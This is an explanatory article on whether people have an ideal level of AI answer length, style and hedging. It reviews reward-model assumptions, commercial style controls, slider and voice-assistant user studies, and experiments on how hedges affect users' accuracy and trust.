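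The model can also fit too easily if it has too many dimensions. Kamiya and colleagues note that a single attribute generally cannot explain all the rankings in a set of data. One remedy is to replace the line with a space of several dimensions, where people still prefer options closer to their ideal. But each added dimension allows more rankings. With five options and four dimensions, all 120 rankings are possible, so the model would fit any data.

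### What reward models assume

When developers train an AI on people's choices between answers, they often first train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score and predicts that people will prefer the one with the higher score. The formula for the score can determine in advance what shape a preference may have.

The simplest formula is linear, such as a fixed number of points per word, so any peak is at an end of the scale, as in the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues. An ideal-point formula scores an answer by how close it is to some best length a, for example −(length − a)². If a is 160 words, a 160-word answer scores highest, followed by answers of 100, 240 and 500 words, an order that no linear formula can produce.

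Researchers cannot detect a peak in the middle with the linear formula or a valley with the ideal-point formula, however good their data. To learn which shape is right, they could estimate a separate score for each person at each level, though that takes many more comparisons.

The best-known attempt to bring Coombs's model into AI training is PAL, short for "pluralistic alignment." *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each user has an ideal point and prefers the answer closest to it. In one version the ideal point is fixed, and in another it depends on the prompt. PAL represents each user's ideal point as a weighted mix of a few prototypes shared by all users, which avoids learning every ideal point from scratch.

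PAL, however, measures distances in a space with many dimensions, not differences in length. A neural network learns this space from people's choices and turns each answer into a point in it. An ideal point there need not give a single peak for length. Suppose the network bends the length scale into a horseshoe, with the shortest and longest answers at its two tips. A user whose ideal point lies between the tips will prefer both the shortest and the longest answers to a medium one, so their preference over length has two peaks even though PAL would describe them perfectly.

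For the same reason, accurate predictions would show that PAL is useful, not that people have an ideal length. Its results also depend heavily on the data. Chen and colleagues tested it on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. PAL predicted 59.3% of choices correctly with one prototype, which gives everyone the same ideal point, 59.7% with five, and 59.5% with ten. These similar results do not necessarily mean that people want much the same thing from a summary, because the people who made these choices had followed strict instructions, and the project had kept only those who agreed well enough with the researchers.

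PAL did much better when Chen and colleagues built disagreement into the data by adding color filters to pictures so that two groups of users favored different colors. It predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a model that assumed everyone had the same preferences. This shows that PAL can find differences between people when they exist, but the differences in this test were artificial.

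Some later work uses the term "ideal point" for models in which a preference need not have a peak. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a version of PAL that multiplies each feature of an answer by the matching number in the user's "ideal point" and adds up the results. Unless something limits the size of the features, this score is linear, so more of a feature with a positive weight is always better. One version of the original PAL uses the same multiplication but first scales the points to a fixed size, so a higher score means the answer is closer to the ideal.

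Pooling many people's choices in one reward model causes the same problem as averaging. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of research that combines voting theory with machine learning, notes that common training methods amount to a voting rule called the Borda count, even when developers don't intend to choose one. Under this rule, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. If half the users always want longer answers and half always want shorter ones, all five lengths get the same total, and the reward model would score them equally, as if nobody cared about length.

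*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models predict individual preferences, using pairs of answers that are equally good in general but differ in how well they meet a particular user's needs. Even the best current models do not do very well. A model that did would be better at predicting what each person chooses, but because the test uses pairs, we could not tell from a high score whether anyone's liking for length or caution has one peak or two.

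## What does a slider change, and where do people set it?

Few AI assistants have a slider like Ana's, which has five levels and changes only the length of an answer. In late 2026 the typical control has three levels, and some companies offer no scale and instead ask users to describe the style they want.

### The controls on offer

ChatGPT users can adjust warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and the use of headers and lists. None of these settings controls length. OpenAI announced them in December 2025, each with three levels (less, default and more), according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. A choice applies to the current chat and every new one, according to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*.

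"More" and "less" are relative to the default. If OpenAI releases a model that is warmer by default, someone who had chosen "more" may find it too warm even though their setting hasn't changed. The default is also the middle level, which would complicate a ranking test in the same way as in Egan's surveys.

Developers who build products on OpenAI's models can set verbosity to low, medium or high for each request. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* lists medium as the default, and its *Create a model response* shows that the setting was still available for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The setting determines a rough range for the answer's length, and instructions in the prompt can adjust the length within that range. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, lists five levels, from low to max, on its reference page *Verbosity*.

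Anthropic will remove the preset Concise, Explanatory and Formal styles from its assistant, Claude, according to *Styles are moving to skills*. Users can instead write their own instructions, which apply to every conversation, or save a style as a "skill" and use it only when they want it. A skill is closer to a per-topic setting.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, still has a menu of styles. Anthropic's *Output styles* lists five: Default, Proactive, Concise, Explanatory and Learning. They have no natural order. For example, it isn't clear whether Learning lies between Concise and Proactive. Until someone arranges the styles on a scale, we can't ask whether a user's preference among them has a single peak.

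Claude has one ordered control, called effort, with five levels from low to max that set how much work the model does on a request. Google mostly has users describe what they want in words. Users of its Gemini assistant can ask in the chat for a shorter reply or a different tone, according to Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*. Google (2026) also announced in September that people who use Gemini in its office software could save instructions about style and tone, which then apply across programs such as Sheets and Gmail.

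### Five sliders and seven tasks

Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents*, gave people real five-level sliders and recorded where they left them. The participants were 327 office and technical workers in the United States, all at one large technology company. The sliders controlled five traits of a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o:

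- Formality, from slang to elaborate grammar and vocabulary.
- Personification, or how far the chatbot talks as if it were a person with its own opinions and experiences.
- Empathy, from ignoring the user's feelings to offering personal emotional support.
- Sociability, from sticking to the task to small talk and many follow-up questions.
- Humor, from none to elaborate wordplay.

Participants first read a written definition and examples of each level. They then set all five sliders for each of seven tasks, in random order. For each task they chatted with the bot for at least two minutes, and its replies changed as they moved the sliders. On average they spent 4.4 minutes and sent almost five messages per task.

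The table gives the average setting, where 1 is very low and 5 is very high. Figures with two decimals are the study's own averages, and those marked ~ are estimates from its regression results.

| Task | Formality | Personification | Empathy | Sociability | Humor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.79 | 2.14 | 2.14 | ~2.0 | ~1.8 |
| Information retrieval | ~2.8 | ~2.5 | 2.34 | ~2.4 | ~1.9 |
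| Customer service | 2.89 | ~2.6 | 2.96 | ~2.5 | 1.77 |
| Scheduling | ~2.6 | ~2.7 | ~2.7 | ~2.5 | ~2.1 |
| Gaming | 2.10 | ~2.8 | ~2.5 | ~2.6 | 2.57 |
| Story writing | ~2.5 | 3.08 | 2.85 | 2.92 | 2.67 |
| Wellbeing | 2.39 | 2.91 | 3.41 | 2.89 | ~2.1 |
| All tasks | 2.58 | 2.68 | 2.70 | 2.53 | 2.14 |

Most of the averages are a little below the middle of the scale. Only empathy for wellbeing and personification for story writing are above it. The averages also change with the task. Participants wanted much more empathy from a chatbot that helps with stress at work than from one that helps with code. They wanted the most formality from customer service and the most humor in stories and games.

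Each person set the sliders for every task, so these differences can't come from different people doing different tasks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used Friedman's test, which ranks the tasks by each person's settings and checks whether people's rankings agree more than they would by chance. The rankings did agree for all five traits (p < 0.001). All 21 pairs of tasks differed significantly on at least one trait, and 17 pairs differed on empathy. This is good evidence that the level people want depends on the task, though the test doesn't show how many people moved their sliders or how far.

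The researchers grouped tasks by their average settings. Wellbeing, gaming and story writing formed one group, and the other four tasks formed another. Coding had the most unusual settings. A developer who wanted per-topic settings without asking users about every topic could start with a few groups like these.

People in technical jobs chose lower levels than people in business jobs for personification (2.44 against 2.83), empathy (2.55 against 2.77), sociability (2.38 against 2.63) and humor (1.97 against 2.24). Only the personification gap remained significant in a regression that controlled for age, gender and task. Levels did not differ significantly by age or gender. All of the gaps between job types are much smaller than the 1.27-level change in empathy from coding to wellbeing.

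### What the averages hide

These participants disagreed a lot, so an average near the middle doesn't necessarily mean that most of them wanted a moderate chatbot. The standard errors for the individual tasks are between 0.06 and 0.08, which with 327 people means a standard deviation of roughly 1.1 to 1.4 levels. If the participants had split evenly across the five levels, the standard deviation would have been 1.41.

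The average of 2.96 for empathy in customer service is therefore close to what we would see if people's choices were spread evenly over the whole scale. Twelve participants objected to empathy from a chatbot in every task, and one wrote that it was "not genuine." Their ideal level is presumably at or near the bottom of the scale for any topic.

An average can reach 5, the top of the scale, only if everyone chooses 5, so an average of 3.41 for empathy is compatible with a large group wanting as much empathy as possible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that participants avoided very humanlike chatbots, perhaps because of the "uncanny valley," the unease people feel around things that are almost but not quite human. Their evidence is that even the most popular traits averaged below 5, which doesn't establish that participants avoided the top of the scale.

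Some comments do support an ideal between the extremes. One participant said that too much formality made answers wordy and unclear, while too little made them seem unreliable. Opposing forces of this kind, which Coombs and Avrunin described, would make that person's preference peak somewhere inside the scale.

Slider positions show at most which level each person likes best, and some participants may have stopped before they found their favorite. Trying every level of all five sliders takes at least 20 moves, four per slider. Participants made an average of 6.3 moves per task, so they hadn't seen most of the alternatives in action.

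Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose that future studies show people a reply at their chosen level alongside replies slightly above and below it. This would test whether people prefer the level they chose to its neighbors. To find a dip in preference further from the chosen level, researchers would have to show people replies at the other levels too.

Participants also knew the chatbot couldn't solve real problems. They were imagining a late delivery or a bug, and someone with a real problem might have less patience for small talk or more need of sympathy. Each participant took part in only one session, so the study can't show whether the same person would choose the same levels on a worse day. Employees of a large technology company may also not want the same things as other people, especially since technical and business staff differed even within this company.

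### One slider, several features

Moving a slider usually changes more than the trait it is named for. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, the sociability slider also changed the length of replies. Their instructions to GPT-4o included sample replies for each level, and the samples for a message about a hiking trip are 1, 5, 7, 30 and 39 words long, from least to most sociable. One participant complained that high sociability was "burying the useful information in unnecessarily wordy answers," and another made a similar complaint about empathy. These participants may have turned the sliders down because of the length, and might have chosen higher settings if the replies had stayed short.

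In the samples, humor replaced help. When a user asks for tips after a cake has gone wrong, only the reply with no humor contains any baking advice, and the other four offer jokes. GPT-4o did not have to copy these samples closely, but people may have set humor low partly because they wanted useful answers. The researchers also suggest that people may not have found GPT-4o's jokes funny.

People who wanted more sociability also tended to want more personification (a correlation of 0.53) and more empathy (0.51). Bhattacharjee and colleagues had set 0.7 as the threshold for treating traits as overlapping, so they concluded that participants saw the five as distinct. The correlations could mean that people who like one of these traits tend to like the others, or that the sliders had some of the same effects on the replies, such as making them chattier. The settings alone can't distinguish between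 these explanations.

A model's replies may also not match the level set on a slider. While designing the study, the researchers found that GPT-4o still expressed moderate to high empathy toward a sad user when the empathy slider was at its lowest level. They then instructed the model to draft a reply, compare it with the slider settings and revise it. In the final study, participants rated the match between settings and replies at 3.75 out of 5 on average, and 94% rated it as at least moderate.

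Without that fix, the slider could have made a single-peaked preference look double-peaked. Suppose level 1 produces medium empathy by mistake, while levels 2 and 3 produce low and medium empathy as intended. Someone whose only ideal is medium empathy would then rank level 2 below levels 1 and 3.

Commercial controls also change several features at once. According to OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.4, higher verbosity makes the model's code longer and more structured, with more explanatory comments. Anthropic says Claude's effort control affects the text of the answer, the model's reasoning and its use of tools. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that Claude Code asks for more context sooner at lower effort, so a programmer who turns the effort down to save time may have to step in more often.

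OpenAI has tried to separate warmth from length. When a user chooses less warmth, OpenAI instructs ChatGPT to make the tone more neutral but keep the answer equally long and complete. OpenAI's warm and neutral sample answers about preparing for a job interview are each 26 words long, but the neutral one has five tips and the warm one has three, because some of its words are encouragement. If a user preferred the neutral answer, we couldn't tell whether they disliked the warmth or wanted the two extra tips.

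### Straight paths and bent paths

We can use geometry to see when this bundling can create a second peak. Suppose Ana cares about an answer's length and warmth, and has one ideal combination of the two. We can plot any answer by how many steps longer and how many steps warmer it is than her ideal. Her ideal is at (0, 0), and she likes other answers less the further they are from that point.

A slider traces a path through this space. Here are two sliders with the same lowest and highest levels.

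| Level | Straight path | Distance from ideal | Bent path | Distance from ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Medium | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | (1.4, 1.4) | 1.98 |
| High | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |

On the straight path, Ana likes the medium level best. On the bent path she likes it least, because it is both too long and too warm, while the low level is only slightly too long and the high level only slightly too warm. Her tastes are the same in both cases, so the two peaks on the second slider come from the path it follows between low and high.

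A straight path cannot do this. At a fraction t of the way from low to high, the square of Ana's distance from her ideal is 1 − 2t + 2t². This is a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at t = 0.5, so her liking rises until the halfway mark and falls afterward. For any other straight path and ideal point, the coefficient of t² is still positive, so the curve is still a U. The slider may cover only one side of the U, and then her liking peaks at an end of the scale. The result also holds if Ana cares more about warmth than about length, since stretching one axis leaves a straight line straight.

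Medium can be the worst level even if length and warmth never decrease along the path, so the problem isn't limited to the bent path in the table, which may look contrived because both features rise and then fall. Suppose the low level is two steps too short and has the right warmth. Moving to medium adds two steps of warmth and no length, and moving to high adds two steps of length and no warmth. The low answer is too short, the high one is too warm, and the medium one is both. Medium is 2.83 steps from Ana's ideal, compared with 2 for the others, so she again likes it least.

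The samples for the empathy slider in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study also differ in more than empathy. When a customer asks what is happening with an order, the least empathetic reply says when it will arrive. The medium reply only remarks that the customer is upset about the delay. The most empathetic reply sympathizes and offers to help track the order. Empathy rises with each level, but practical help disappears in the middle and then returns. A customer who mainly wants to know about the order might well rank the medium reply last without disliking moderate empathy.

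One remedy is to control the features separately. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, warns that labels such as "friendly" and "empathetic" can be ambiguous, and recommends specifying choices such as when to acknowledge a problem and whether to add reassurance or a sign-off. A researcher testing a slider could also first measure the length and content of the replies at each level. If the replies at only one level lack useful information, a valley there may have little to do with the labeled trait.

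## Do people have an ideal answer length?

Length is easier to study than warmth or caution because anyone can count words, but the evidence seems to conflict. People who compare two written answers tend to choose the longer one, while people who try out voice assistants often choose a shorter reply. A person with one ideal length could do both, depending on the answers on offer.

### Raters tend to pick the longer answer

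Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, looked at HH-RLHF, a public collection of human choices between pairs of AI answers. The people choosing tended to favor the longer answer. The paper shows this in a chart but doesn't quantify it.

The paper's numbers are about AI judges, which developers use as a cheap substitute for human raters. OpenAI's GPT-4 disagreed with human raters 33 percentage points more often when they had picked the shorter answer than when they had picked the longer one. For the older GPT-3.5, the gap was 43 points. Humans tended to prefer longer answers, and the AI judges preferred them more strongly. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that reward models and AI judges favored wordy and confident answers when they had no information about the user. Training a model to score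 well with such judges is likely to make it write more, whether or not its users want that.

Medical experts also tend to choose longer answers. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), more than 736 clinicians made 26,804 blind comparisons between answers from 13 AI models, and the winning answers were systematically longer than the losing ones. For 5,168 of the comparisons, the researchers also tested how well various features predicted the winner, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing. Length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.59, compared with 0.55 for the clinicians' ratings of accuracy and harmlessness.

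The 0.59 score combines length with clarity and completeness, so it doesn't isolate the appeal of length. Clinicians may also have rated an answer as more complete partly because they liked it. And these three features overlap a lot with the ratings of accuracy and harmlessness. All the features together scored 0.73, only about 0.18 more than accuracy and harmlessness alone.

### Users often want less

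In *Keep it Short* (Haas, Rietzler and colleagues, 2022), 72 people made eight requests to a voice assistant and heard three styles of reply to each. When they asked for the population of the United States, they heard a minimal reply ("328 million"), a keyword reply ("US population: 328 million") and a full sentence. The minimal replies lasted a median of 1.1 seconds, the keyword replies 2.4 and the full sentences 4.0. For commands, the minimal reply was either "Okay" or no speech.

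After hearing all three, participants chose a favorite for each request. The researchers dropped one person who gave inconsistent answers.

| Request | Minimal | Keyword | Full sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 23% | 39% | 38% |
| Calendar | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| News | 13% | 39% | 48% |
| US population | 34% | 46% | 20% |
| Set a timer | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| Play music | 31% | 39% | 30% |
| Set a reminder | 10% | 46% | 44% |
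| Change background color | 44% | 35% | 21% |

No style won a majority for any request. The keyword reply was the most common favorite for five requests, the full sentence for two and the minimal reply for one.

The table also shows that many people's favorites depended on the request. The minimal reply was the favorite of 44% of participants when they changed the background color but only 10% when they set a reminder, so at least 34% had different favorites for these two requests.

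The keyword reply is the median favorite for all eight requests. If everyone's preference over the three styles had a single peak, the keyword reply would therefore beat either alternative in a majority vote on every request. For news, it would beat full sentences by only 52% to 48%, and that lead would disappear if a few of the people who liked the minimal reply best preferred a full sentence to keywords.

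Written answers can also be longer than they need to be. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduced YapBench, a test of 304 prompts that need only a very short response. Some are factual questions, some ask for a single line of code, and some are too vague to answer, such as "help." For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest correct, clear and sufficient response, then counted how many extra characters each of 76 models produced.

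GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, came closest to the minimum, typically exceeding it by 23 characters. GPT-5.2 averaged 87 extra characters across the three kinds of prompt, with 190 on vague prompts but only 21 on one-line code. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, though the correlation with release date was weak (0.21).

YapBench doesn't measure what users like. The researchers chose prompts for which they thought a short answer was ideal, and no users rated the results. Someone who asks for the largest planet may enjoy learning that Jupiter is about 11 times as wide as Earth. An excess of 87 characters is only about 15 words, which take a few seconds to read.

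### Three lengths of the same answer

Rey, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding User Preferences of Voice Assistant Answer Structures for Personal Health Data*, collected the kind of rankings the ranking test needs. They used the same three styles as Haas and colleagues, but for questions such as "What was my average heart rate in the last hour?" In one study 33 people ranked the styles for four questions, and in another 49 people ranked them for six.

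This time the longest style, full sentences, was the most common favorite overall. In the first study, people who didn't choose it often chose the minimal reply, at the other end of the scale. A group can split between the two ends of a scale even if each person in it has a single peak, so this split doesn't show that anyone has two peaks.

With three levels, a preference fails the test only if the middle one comes last. Rey and colleagues report how often each style came first, but not how often the keyword reply came last, so the published results don't settle the matter, though the full rankings could. Someone who ranked the styles at random would pass the test on all four questions about 20% of the time and on all six about 9% of the time, so if most participants passed on every question, that would be good evidence of single peaks.

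If many people did rank the keyword reply last, its length might not be the reason. Rey and colleagues point out that people speak in fragments and in full sentences, but not in the style of "Average heart rate last hour, 71 beats per minute." That makes the keyword reply, the middle level, the least natural of the three. Haas and colleagues also caution that their styles don't form a true scale. A cleaner test would use five answers written in ordinary sentences, each keeping everything in the one before it and adding the next most useful point.

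### Why the results differ

Longer answers usually contain more information, so a rater who picks one may want the information and only tolerate the length. In the study by Haas and colleagues, the keyword replies and full sentences contained nearly the same information, and the preference for longer answers disappeared. For six of the eight requests, more people chose the keyword reply as their favorite than chose the full sentence, though for some of these the margin was only one or two people.

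People minded the minimal reply more when they needed the information it left out. When the request was for a blue background, 44% favored the minimal reply, but only 10% did when it was for a 5 p.m. reminder. This may be because users can see whether the background is blue but can't tell from "Okay" whether the assistant heard the right time. The theory of rising and falling value predicts this shift, because the extra words were worth more when there was no other way to check. The comparison isn't perfect, since the minimal reply was silence for the background and "Okay" for the reminder.

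Raters may also be rewarding the appearance of information. Elhassan and colleagues report that clinicians found notable errors in 24% of ratings for short answers and 50% for long ones. Longer answers were therefore not generally more reliable, but hard questions may cause both length and errors, so a shorter answer to the same question might not have been more accurate. Saito and colleagues describe an earlier, more direct test on AI judges, in which researchers padded lists by repeating items. The padding fooled GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 less than 10% of the time. The same experiment with human raters would show how much they like length for its own sake.

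Another possible explanation is that reading time matters less to raters than to users. A rater has to read both answers anyway and doesn't need to act on either. In the best-length formula from earlier, halving the penalty for each word raises the ideal from 161 words to 230. People using voice assistants can't easily avoid the extra time, because they can't skim. However, participants in the health studies also had to listen, and they rated full sentences as no less efficient than minimal replies, even though the full sentences took more than twice as long. A few extra seconds may be too short to notice. To test this explanation, researchers could ask some people to rate a set of answers and others to use the same answers to complete a timed task.

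The range of lengths people are shown also matters. If Ana's ideal is 300 words and every answer she sees has between 50 and 250, she will always pick the longer one, and it will look as if she wants answers to be as long as possible. The data that developers collect may well have this problem. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of more than 40,000 human comparisons in which the average answer had about 1,700 characters, or fewer than 300 words. Raters were instructed to skip any request that called for more than 2,000 words. In the voice studies, the longest replies were only a sentence or two, so a person who always chose the full sentence might still hate a paragraph.

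Researchers could check existing data for an ideal length by measuring how often the longer answer wins at different lengths. If it usually wins when both answers are under 200 words but usually loses when both are over 800, raters as a group prefer a length in between. A single win rate for all pairs would not show this reversal.

Like averages, pooled data can hide differences between people. HH-RLHF has only one human judgment for each pair of responses, so it can't show whether two people would disagree about them. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments for each pair, but kept only the three that agreed most and discarded pairs on which even those three disagreed strongly. This makes sense if disagreement comes from carelessness, but it removes evidence of different tastes in length if those are the cause.

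### What moves the preferred length

What people ask for has the clearest effect on the answer length they prefer. For news, 48% of participants liked full sentences best, compared with 20% for the population question. Haas and colleagues suggest this is because people are used to newsreaders, who speak in full sentences. The results for health data also suggest that the request matters, since a bare "71 beats per minute" leaves it unclear whether the figure covers the last hour or the last week. But participants in the health studies were also older, about 35 on average, compared with a median age of 23 in the earlier study.

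Age itself may affect the length people prefer. Haas and colleagues found that older participants preferred longer replies, though the correlation was weak (0.25). They also tested gender, interest in technology and five personality traits, but found no statistically significant links. Eight independent tests have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one significant result by luck, so the result for age is tentative.

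The finding of no link with personality is also tentative. The questionnaire had only ten items for five traits, and with 71 people a correlation below about 0.23 would not have been significant, so the study could have missed a modest effect. A person's way of speaking may be a better guide than a questionnaire. In *People Want Voice Assistants to Mirror Them* (2019), Apple researchers found that people trusted and liked an assistant more when it imitated their conversational style. If this extends to length, more talkative people should want longer replies.

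There is less evidence on how expertise affects preferred length. The clinicians' choices show that experts, too, tend to pick longer answers, but the study had no comparison group of patients or other laypeople. In theory, expertise could raise or lower the preferred length. Experts read technical text quickly, so a long answer takes them less time, but they learn less from it because they already know some of what it says.

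People may also want different things at work and at home, or in a noisy place and a quiet one. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) included such differences in a test of AI assistants with four simulated users, each with 14 preferences about how an assistant should behave. Of these 56 preferences, 18 differed between work and personal life. They took most of the preferences from the scripts of two television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, so the figure is weak evidence about real users. Rey and colleagues suggest that people want shorter replies when they are distracted, but did not test this.

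### Longer than needed

The right length depends so much on the request that it makes little sense to ask for a person's ideal number of words. The HelpSteer3 instructions account for this by having raters judge verbosity "under the context of the length expectations set by the prompt," on a scale from 1 (succinct) to 5 (verbose). If a user asks a yes-or-no question, "yes" is succinct, while an answer that restates the question and adds an explanation is verbose. The same explanation would be short if the user had asked for an essay, so two answers with the same number of words can get opposite ratings.

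The instructions also say that this rating should normally have no direct effect on which answer a rater prefers. Irrelevant detail counts against an answer's clarity, and missing information counts against its completeness. Raters may use length itself only to break a tie. If raters follow these rules, their choices are weak evidence of how long they would like answers to be. The scale also describes its middle level as "adequate for conveying a full response," which would draw anyone asked to pick an ideal level toward the middle.

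Someone can have a stable taste in answer length without a fixed ideal word count if length is measured relative to what the question needs. Suppose Ana likes answers to be about 20 words longer than necessary. Her ideal is 22 words for a question that needs 2, and 220 for one that needs 200. She could leave a slider for extra words at 20, but would have to adjust a slider for total words whenever the needed length changed.

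Whether a person has a single ideal still depends on the unit. YapBench subtracts the sufficient length from the actual length, so on its scale Ana has the same ideal for both questions. If we divided instead, her ideal would be 11 times the sufficient length for the first question and only 1.1 times for the second. Someone who wants every answer to be 50% longer than necessary would have the same ideal ratio for every question, but their ideal number of extra words would vary. To find out which description fits a person, researchers would have to record what length that person prefers for many questions that need very different amounts of explanation.

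They would also have to decide what counts as sufficient, and people may not agree. Borisov and colleagues revised or removed prompts when their reviewers kept disagreeing about the shortest adequate answer. When a user asks for a reminder, "Okay" is enough if they trust the assistant to set it correctly, but a user who has missed an appointment because of a misheard time may regard "Get cake, 5 p.m." as the minimum. Both may want no more than they need, but a relative scale based on one user's idea of sufficiency would make the other seem to have a different taste in length.

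## Do people have an ideal amount of hedging?

An AI can hedge more by hedging a larger share of its answers or by wording each hedge more strongly, with "I'm not sure, but" instead of "probably." Researchers have varied both, but their results are hard to compare, partly because some measured how much people liked an AI and others measured how well people did with its help.

### Hedges that helped people and put them off

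Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight. One of these groups saw no hedges. The other two saw hedges on a randomly chosen half of the answers, worded in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

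| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Wish to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges made people's own answers more accurate, but lowered their confidence in the AI and their wish to use it. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on any of the three. People who saw impersonal hedges wanted to use the AI significantly more than people who saw the same number of first-person hedges, so people must care about more than the number of hedges.

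Surprisingly, these hedges helped even though they were placed at random and so couldn't help readers identify the wrong answers. They seem to have made people warier of the AI in general. People in the first-person group got 75.7% of questions right when the AI hedged and 73.6% when it didn't, a difference that was not significant. Both figures are well above the 63.9% for people who saw no hedges. General wariness helped because this AI was wrong half the time, and people with no AI did best.

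The same wariness could do harm when the AI is more accurate. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) describes the opposite experiment, in which researchers made an AI's advice look more confident than it should have been. Participants answered a question, saw the advice and answered again. The exaggerated confidence improved their final answers on nearly all of the four tasks. It helped more on the two where the advice was right 87% and 90% of the time than on the two where it was right 78% of the time. The most helpful amount of hedging therefore seems to depend on how accurate the AI is, so a developer would have to find it again for each new model.

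### The level people like and the level that helps them

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the best amount of hedging depends on the measure. Of the three versions with AI, the one with first-person hedges on half the answers gave the best results, but people were least keen to use it.

Only the wish to use the AI is direct evidence of whether preferences have a single peak. Accuracy could be highest at a level of hedging that nobody enjoys. A developer might still choose that level for the sake of accuracy, but should not describe it as what users prefer.

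Participants also rated the AI before the researchers reminded them that some of its answers might have been wrong. People who had trusted an unhedged answer and gotten the question wrong may not have realized their mistake. If they had seen their scores first, they might have wanted more hedging. Their preference after seeing their scores would arguably be a better guide for a default setting, but Kim and colleagues did not measure it.

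The difference matters for training because raters who compare two answers usually pick the one they like more as they read. If they dislike "I'm not sure," training on their choices will remove hedges even where the hedges would have prevented mistakes.

### Ten answers, three of them wrong

The same amount of hedging can help or mislead a user, depending on which answers the assistant hedges. Suppose Ana asks her assistant ten questions, and it gets three wrong and hedges three. If it hedges the three wrong answers, Ana can check those and rely on the rest. If it hedges three correct ones instead, she wastes time checking them and believes all three errors.

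In the earlier model of hedging, a warning on a wrong answer is worth 9 to the reader and a warning on a correct one is worth −1. The table uses these values to show how much different numbers of hedges are worth to Ana in total.

| Number of hedges | Wrong answers hedged first | Random placement (average) | Correct answers hedged first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 27 | 6 | −3 |
| 7 | 23 | 14 | −7 |
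| 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With perfect placement, three hedges are best for Ana, and each additional one is a small nuisance. With random placement, she should want as many as possible. If the assistant hedges its correct answers first, seven hedges are worse than none but ten are best, so her preference has two peaks. Her values are the same in all three columns. Hedging in exactly the wrong order is an extreme case, but it shows how a survey about the amount of hedging could instead measure how well the hedges are placed.

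In practice, hedges can be placed poorly enough to matter. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 210 people in the UK were shown recorded games in which a person tells an AI which puzzle pieces to place. Participants took that person's role and decided whether to accept each of the AI's moves. Three of the five groups couldn't see the board but read a precise description of the piece the AI had chosen. One of these three groups saw no added hedges. Another saw hedges that the researchers had added to about half of the wrong moves. The third saw the same hedge wording wherever the AI's own uncertainty was high.

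| | No added hedges | Hedges on wrong moves | Hedges where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct moves accepted | 78.6% | 73.7% | 60.1% |
| Wrong moves accepted | 57.1% | 36.4% | 50.2% |
| How confident the AI sounded (0–100) | 85.7 | 58.5 | 56.6 |

Hedges on wrong moves made people much better at telling good moves from bad. Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty made people worse at this than no hedges, mainly because they rejected so many correct moves. The AI's estimates of its own accuracy were no better than chance for the moves in this study.

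The two groups probably saw different numbers of hedges, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate placement. The accurate hedges covered roughly a third of all moves, while the researchers set the AI's threshold to hedge on about half. But the AI sounded about equally unsure in both versions, so a difference in overall tone is unlikely to explain the results. The accurate hedges also required the answer key, which no AI has in actual use.

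An AI may be able to flag some kinds of error and not others. Poelitz and colleagues had three OpenAI models pick pieces based on instructions. The models' uncertainty rose when the instructions became vaguer, as it should. But when the researchers added pieces that looked like the right one, the models made many more mistakes and were hardly more uncertain. They often picked one look-alike almost as confidently as they would have picked the right piece. A user whose questions tend to produce this kind of error would find the hedges nearly useless at any setting.

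These acceptance rates measure what helps people, not what they like. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, asked eight AI users aged 16 to 29 how they would feel if an AI's stated confidence turned out to be misplaced. The participants found low confidence in a correct answer confusing but acceptable. They considered high confidence in a wrong answer far worse, and one said they would "probably not use AI again." They wanted the AI's confidence to match its accuracy.

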